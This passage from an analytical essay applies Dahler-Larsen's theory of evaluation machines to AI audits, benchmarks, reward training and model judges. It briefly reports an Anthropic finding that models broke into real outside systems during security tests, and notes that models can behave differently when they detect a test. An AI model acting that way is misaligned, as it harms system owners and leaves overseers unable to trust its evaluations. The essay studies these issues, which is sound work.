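METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, works quite differently. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contains a long section on misalignment, meaning that an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section sets out the company's case as a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, and the seventh is that the company has considered the right threats. Readers can dispute each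 claim separately, which they cannot do with a score.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

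METR and Anthropic would have given the same answer on a form that recorded only the level of risk. The form would have left out their disagreement about the evidence, which matters more for the future than their agreement on the risk, since limited capabilities will not protect anyone for long if the models keep improving.

METR's verdicts also differ between reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

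METR's reviews are still not a model for everyone else. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. Dahler-Larsen worries about evaluators whom nobody can challenge, but here the evaluated company had power over the evaluator. The restrictions were greater in a larger project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for a good deal.

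The three cases compare as follows:

| Feature | Local Law 144 | Canada's assessment | METR's misalignment review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Yes, but employers largely judge whether it applies | Yes, for federal systems within its scope | No, the company agreed to it |
| Repeated | Yearly, while the tool is in use | Before launch and after changes | Part of a series, with varying scope and access |
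| Depersonalised | Formula yes, decision on coverage no | Scoring yes, answers no | No, named reviewers give their own judgement |
| Burden on the evaluated party | Supplying data, paying an auditor, publishing results | Answering the questionnaire, then duties by level | Writing the risk report and sharing it |

Canada's assessment fits the ideal type best, Local Law 144 fits it more in design than in operation, and METR's review hardly fits it at all. The review's named authors and open disagreement make it more like the evaluations of reflexive modernity, though it includes far fewer perspectives than they did.

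The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that audits place the main burden of holding AI to account on those with the fewest resources. In New York, for example, a rejected applicant would have to find the audit, understand the ratios, suspect a violation and reach the right person at the city. The last row of the table omits this burden, which Dahler-Larsen's hospital examples do not bring to mind.

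### Are AI audits too contested to become machines?

An evaluation machine needs agreed procedures, and AI auditing has few. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* observed in 2022 that there was no settled understanding of what an algorithmic audit is. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) still found people using "auditing", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Dahler-Larsen holds that an evaluation must be harder to challenge than its object, so one might expect such audits to fail.

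Local Law 144 supports this up to a point, because employers could use a disputed definition to stay outside the system. Canada's questionnaire is hardly better founded, since no scientific evidence shows that good mitigation is worth 15 per cent or that human judgement becomes necessary just above 50. Departments must still accept the score, because the Treasury Board has authority over them. Disagreement about methods seems to weaken an evaluation mainly when the evaluated party can exploit it.

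Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build AI also play a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations that policymakers want to use to govern it. The schools in Dahler-Larsen's examples mostly have to accept the criteria they are given. If a large AI company helps write the criteria, a more standardised system could settle the argument on the company's terms.

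### Is there too little evaluation of AI?

Dahler-Larsen's criticism assumes a society with plenty of evaluation, which is doubtful in the case of AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, and also drew on interviews with developers. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content better, but they can't find out on their own what data a company used or what its training cost.

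*Reality Check* (2025) adds that existing methods mostly miss what happens after people start using a system. It separates a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term impacts of using it and from broader changes in society. An audit of one hiring tool might find no problem with its outputs, even though dozens of employers use the tool and all reject the same people. This is the gap Dahler-Larsen describes between microquality and macroquality. *Reality Check* identifies it through different reasoning and treats it as a reason to evaluate more.

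Dahler-Larsen wants more evaluation of wars, so he could accept most of this. He could add that a shortage of evaluation does not justify evaluation machines in particular.

But Reuel and colleagues also found that developers often give disclosure a low priority unless it helps to sell a product or a regulator requires it. If so, evaluation will stay scarce as long as it is voluntary, and the obvious remedy is to make it mandatory. Being mandatory is the first feature of an evaluation machine, and governments chose to require evaluation through Canada's assessment and Local Law 144.

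Some audits do change what companies do. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted. One well-known success is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit, Gender Shades. It showed that face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still made many more errors on darker-skinned women. The comparison covers only five companies, but it suggests that public naming made a difference. No law had required Gender Shades, and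 Buolamwini and Gebru published it under their own names.

Preparing for an audit can also uncover problems, although Dahler-Larsen counts such preparation as a cost. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth case, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

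## Do benchmarks and automated evaluations change the AI systems they measure?

Developers and researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI models. Benchmarks can change models because developers notice which scores attract attention and plan their work accordingly, much as teachers plan lessons around a national test. Developers can also train a model towards a score. The training procedure then adjusts the model automatically until its answers score better, without anyone having to interpret the score or decide how to respond to each result. Schools and hospitals have nothing equivalent. Dahler-Larsen's theory is about people who interpret indicators, so it applies fairly easily to developers' plans but much less easily to training.

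### What developers advertise

The best evidence about developers comes from their own announcements. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that eleven major developers released in 2025. The announcements for 112 of these models mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones.

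Developers mostly used different tests. Of the benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in just one release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, which uses problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half the releases. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements presented it as a coding test, while others called it a test of "reasoning" or "cost-efficient intelligence".

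AI developers can choose which tests to take and rename them afterwards, which a school cannot do with a national test. Some developers also write the tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. In Dahler-Larsen's terms, this belongs to the domain of roles, because the evaluated party has become an examiner. It also means that developers influence benchmarks, and a test that only one company uses can hardly discipline the rest of the field.

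Ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks tested mathematics in some form, including several that claimed to measure general knowledge or reasoning. During 2025, announcements mentioned mathematics and coding less often and more often mentioned tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) describes how a benchmark might cause such a shift: once a laboratory can measure something, it can make it a priority and improve the score step by step. But developers may equally have decided to build agents first and then looked for suitable tests. One year of announcements is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

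*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI systems may remain unable to keep learning over long periods partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for that ability. Researchers could test this by checking whether progress on an ability speeds up after a good benchmark appears, compared with similar abilities that still lack one.

Older evidence suggests more concentration than the 2025 announcements do. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of tens of thousands of machine-learning papers, which found that researchers were using fewer and fewer datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Academic researchers had apparently converged on a few common tests, whereas companies promoting products have reasons to pick tests on which those products do well.

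Some benchmarks also reflect a worldview. The creators of MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two of the most popular, explicitly aim to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Baack and colleagues argue that this ambition has partly displaced the question of whether the tests measure reasoning at all. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that researchers, such as those studying harms in a particular community, find it easier to gain recognition if they present their work as a benchmark. Like Dahler-Larsen's claim about PISA, this is an interpretation, though a plausible one.

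*The Benchmark Trap* also gives an example from the domain of knowledge. Large bodies of research on toxic language relied on the single, disputed definition of toxicity used by Perspective API, a tool that scores comments. There is least evidence for effects on timing. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) cites Campolo's argument that frequent benchmarking favours small immediate gains over risky long-term work, but none of these studies measured whether researchers had shortened their projects.

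Criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, seems to have had little effect on its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of its text-only chemistry and biology answers. More than 60 per cent of the benchmark's mentions came after that report. The benchmark was new that year, so its use might have grown even faster without the criticism. Still, its continued use is hard to reconcile with Dahler-Larsen's view that a heavily contested evaluation cannot operate.

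None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias. Baack and colleagues deliberately left out model cards, the more technical documents where developers usually report such results, so the finding covers only the tests that companies advertise.

### When the test defines the ability

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) offers a theory of how benchmarks narrow what counts as progress. To measure an open-ended ability such as reasoning, researchers turn it into tasks with definite answers. Others take success on the tasks as evidence of the ability. Developers then improve their models on the tasks, and eventually "reasoning" comes to mean whatever the tasks measure. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this process from Goodhart's law because the target itself changes. The process closely resembles what Dahler-Larsen calls the advanced form of indicator fixation.

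Kalaitzidis applies the theory to a proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for AI that learns on its own. They complain that current models learn essentially nothing after release, and they want a new design that learns from its surroundings. But according to Kalaitzidis, they would still judge a system by how quickly it reaches a set standard on set tasks. A conventional model could pass by brute force, and the test would not distinguish it from the new design.

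Kalaitzidis's argument is theoretical, but he states what would refute it. His method has no advantage if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in really new situations as well as tests designed with his method do.

His more ambitious claim is that current evaluation limits what AI can achieve. AI models now solve open mathematical problems, for which no benchmark had an answer key, so they have learned more than how to pass tests. Yet popular benchmarks also cover mathematics more heavily than any other subject, which fits the idea that models develop the abilities that benchmarks measure. A simpler explanation for their success in mathematics is that a computer can often check the answer, which makes it easy to train a model towards a score.

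### Training towards a score

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that uses scores as rewards. In a simple version, a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a program scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If three are right, the average is 0.375. The procedure then changes the model slightly to make answers like the three above the average more likely and answers like the other five less likely. After many problems, the model becomes good at producing whatever the program counts as right.

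In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser and colleagues argue that this makes AI different from schools. Teachers have to understand a test, think of a way to adapt and carry it out, and they often stubbornly ignore obvious ways to raise a score, while a model in training does none of this. The architect of Denmark's publication indicator relied on this kind of stubbornness in researchers.

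Taking a test does not in itself change a model, so Gasser and colleagues overstate the case when they write that nothing stands between evaluation and adaptation. Developers decide which scores to use in training, and they are supposed to keep a benchmark's questions out of the training data. This sometimes fails. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a secret test may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

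More broadly, they argue that the companies that build models, the people who test them and the competition between them all belong to one institutional system, so no measurement is fully separate from what it measures. They recommend that regulators track how benchmarks lose their value, and that every major evaluation framework have an expiry date.

Training towards a score doesn't fit any of Dahler-Larsen's five domains well. The nearest is content, since the model learns some things at the expense of others. But a constitutive effect in his sense also involves people's ideas, and the training procedure has none. By itself, such training is closer to Goodhart's law, because the model can score higher without getting better at what the developers wanted. It becomes constitutive when developers start to accept the high score as their definition of the ability.

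### A proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. He wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

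Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, then reverse the sign to get the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

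The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began resolving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan therefore predicts that if companies limit only pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, and warns that this may be more dangerous.

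This is a forecast about developers' plans. Companies would move their effort to a kind of training that the limit doesn't count, rather than train models to get a worse loss. The loss would still measure prediction correctly, but it would become a poorer guide to what models can do. Dahler-Larsen's theory adds a further possibility, though Kaplan's argument doesn't need it. If companies and governments came to define a dangerous model as one with a loss below a certain threshold, a model with a loss above it might seem safe by definition.

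The forecast depends on how companies would write the limits. Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so the limits could also cover reinforcement learning if the other measurements are good.

A second problem is that losses are hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The model that divides the passage into 1,000 pieces has a loss per piece of 0.90, while the one that divides it into 1,250 has a loss per piece of 0.72 and appears much closer to the limit. Anthropic thus has an interest in objecting to a simple version of the rule, though this doesn't make Kaplan's argument about reinforcement learning wrong. Each company also measures its models on its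 own private code, which keeps the test out of training but prevents outsiders from checking the result.

### When models do the judging

A simple program can check a sum, but not whether an essay is good or a piece of advice is harmful. Developers increasingly use a model judge for this, an AI model that scores another model's output. They give the judge the question, the answer and written criteria, and it returns a score or chooses the better of two answers. They can then use the scores to rank models or as rewards in training. If the criteria favour completeness, for instance, and the judge scores longer answers as more complete even when they aren't, training will produce longer answers.

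This process still involves human judgement, because people wrote the criteria and human judgements helped shape the judge during training. Jankowska (2026), in *When models judge models*, draws on fieldwork in a Beijing university computer science laboratory to argue that automated evaluation moves judgement into a hidden layer of the system, so that standards people chose look like properties of the machine. The published abstract states this argument without the observations behind it. On this account, automated evaluation is "depersonalised" in a more literal sense than Dahler-Larsen's evaluation machines were, because people still made the judgements in Sweden's university inspections. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the human judgement needed to make new tests is scarce and that companies undervalue it, which is an economic reason to expect more automation.

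*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on people working alongside such a judge. In it, 71 students at an American university looked for faults in an AI shopping assistant. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half started with the agents. One agent suggested attacks. Another, called the Detector, read the conversation, identified the type of failure, explained it and assigned a risk level. The third drafted the report.

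| Result | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attempts rated high or critical risk | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The agents seem to have made the students much more effective, but the students decided what counted as a success after seeing the Detector's output. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect a change in how they judged success. The Detector found a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and in 96 per cent of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Students also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

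The students did not always accept the Detector's reports, however. They counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so in at least 224 cases they recorded no successful attack although the Detector had reported a failure. Several complained that the Detector reported too much. The agents influenced how students described the assistant's behaviour more than whether they thought an attack had worked, which is the kind of effect Dahler-Larsen means when he writes about how people know things.

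Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI in online commerce. The practitioners wanted somebody to evaluate the auditing agents too. They asked when the agents' attacks had last been updated, and worried that an AI auditor would share the blind spots of the model it audited. The experiment gave some reason for this worry, since the agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Repeated audits are also hard to compare. If an audit finds fewer failures this month than last, the assistant may have improved, or someone may have changed the Detector.

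One practitioner said that the job used to be attacking AI systems and is now "to manage the red teaming agents" that attack them. The evidence for this change is a handful of interviews. Dahler-Larsen complains that institutions rarely evaluate their evaluation systems, but these practitioners saw the need at once, perhaps because an AI auditor is obviously the same kind of thing as the system it audits.

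### Why benchmarks have worked

Benchmarks have a good record in machine learning, which Moritz Hardt tries to explain in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In the basic method, researchers divide data into a training set and a test set, let people do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. Hardt knows the complaints about narrow goals and gaming, but he thinks benchmarks drive progress and are worth preserving, even though they are now in crisis.

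Benchmarks let researchers use any method, which weakens the charge that benchmarks are gatekeepers. A newcomer with an unfashionable idea only has to score well and doesn't have to persuade senior colleagues that the idea is respectable. A system of expert judgement could well be more conservative.

Rankings can also remain reliable after years of competition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, but their order stayed much the same. The old scores were too high, but researchers who had used them to choose between models had usually chosen the better one.

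That result may not carry over to today's general-purpose models. ImageNet's competitors mostly trained on the same pictures, whereas developers now use their own largely undisclosed data. Some may also have trained their models more for a given test than others have. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a benchmark score can overstate or understate what a model can do in practice, depending on how much the test differs from real use.

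Researchers can depend less on any single test by combining many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by estimating one ability for each model and one difficulty for each test, which lets them compare models even when some tests have become too easy for the best of them. But a single number cannot show that one model is better at some kinds of work and worse at others. Gasser and colleagues object to combined scores for a similar reason: a company might make an AI agent safer but its decisions less transparent, and one overall score would hide the trade-off. Two models could also get the same combined score even though experts who graded their work by hand would clearly prefer one of them.

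### Several evaluations at once

The research group Epoch AI has suggested entering AI systems in contests where people already judge one another's work, to see whether a model could win a best-paper award, publish in a law review or win a short-story competition. These tests would be messier than benchmarks but would draw on standards that many people already share. They might also change those standards, if editors began to write their criteria with AI submissions in mind.

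Ratner and Thylstrup (2026) propose "evaluation ecologies" as an alternative to the picture of a single machine imposing its criteria. Drawing on Danish schools and Dutch psychiatric clinics, they treat evaluation as plural and negotiated. Dahler-Larsen had already moved partly in this direction when he wondered whether "web of evaluation" might describe Swedish schools better than "machine".

An ecology better describes the 2025 announcements, in which developers chose among 231 benchmarks and disagreed about what those benchmarks measured. The description also suits questions that no answer key can settle. *Futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see* argues that people must deliberate to work out what makes an AI system safe or aligned with human aims, whereas many earlier questions about what machines could do had answers that didn't depend on the evaluator.

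But plurality doesn't give everyone an equal say. In the announcements, developers made most of the choices and the people who use the models made none. Training towards a score leaves even less room for negotiation, because developers have to fix the reward before training can use it. Anyone who wants to dispute what counts as a good answer has to reach the people writing the criteria before the reward is fixed, or persuade them to retrain the model.
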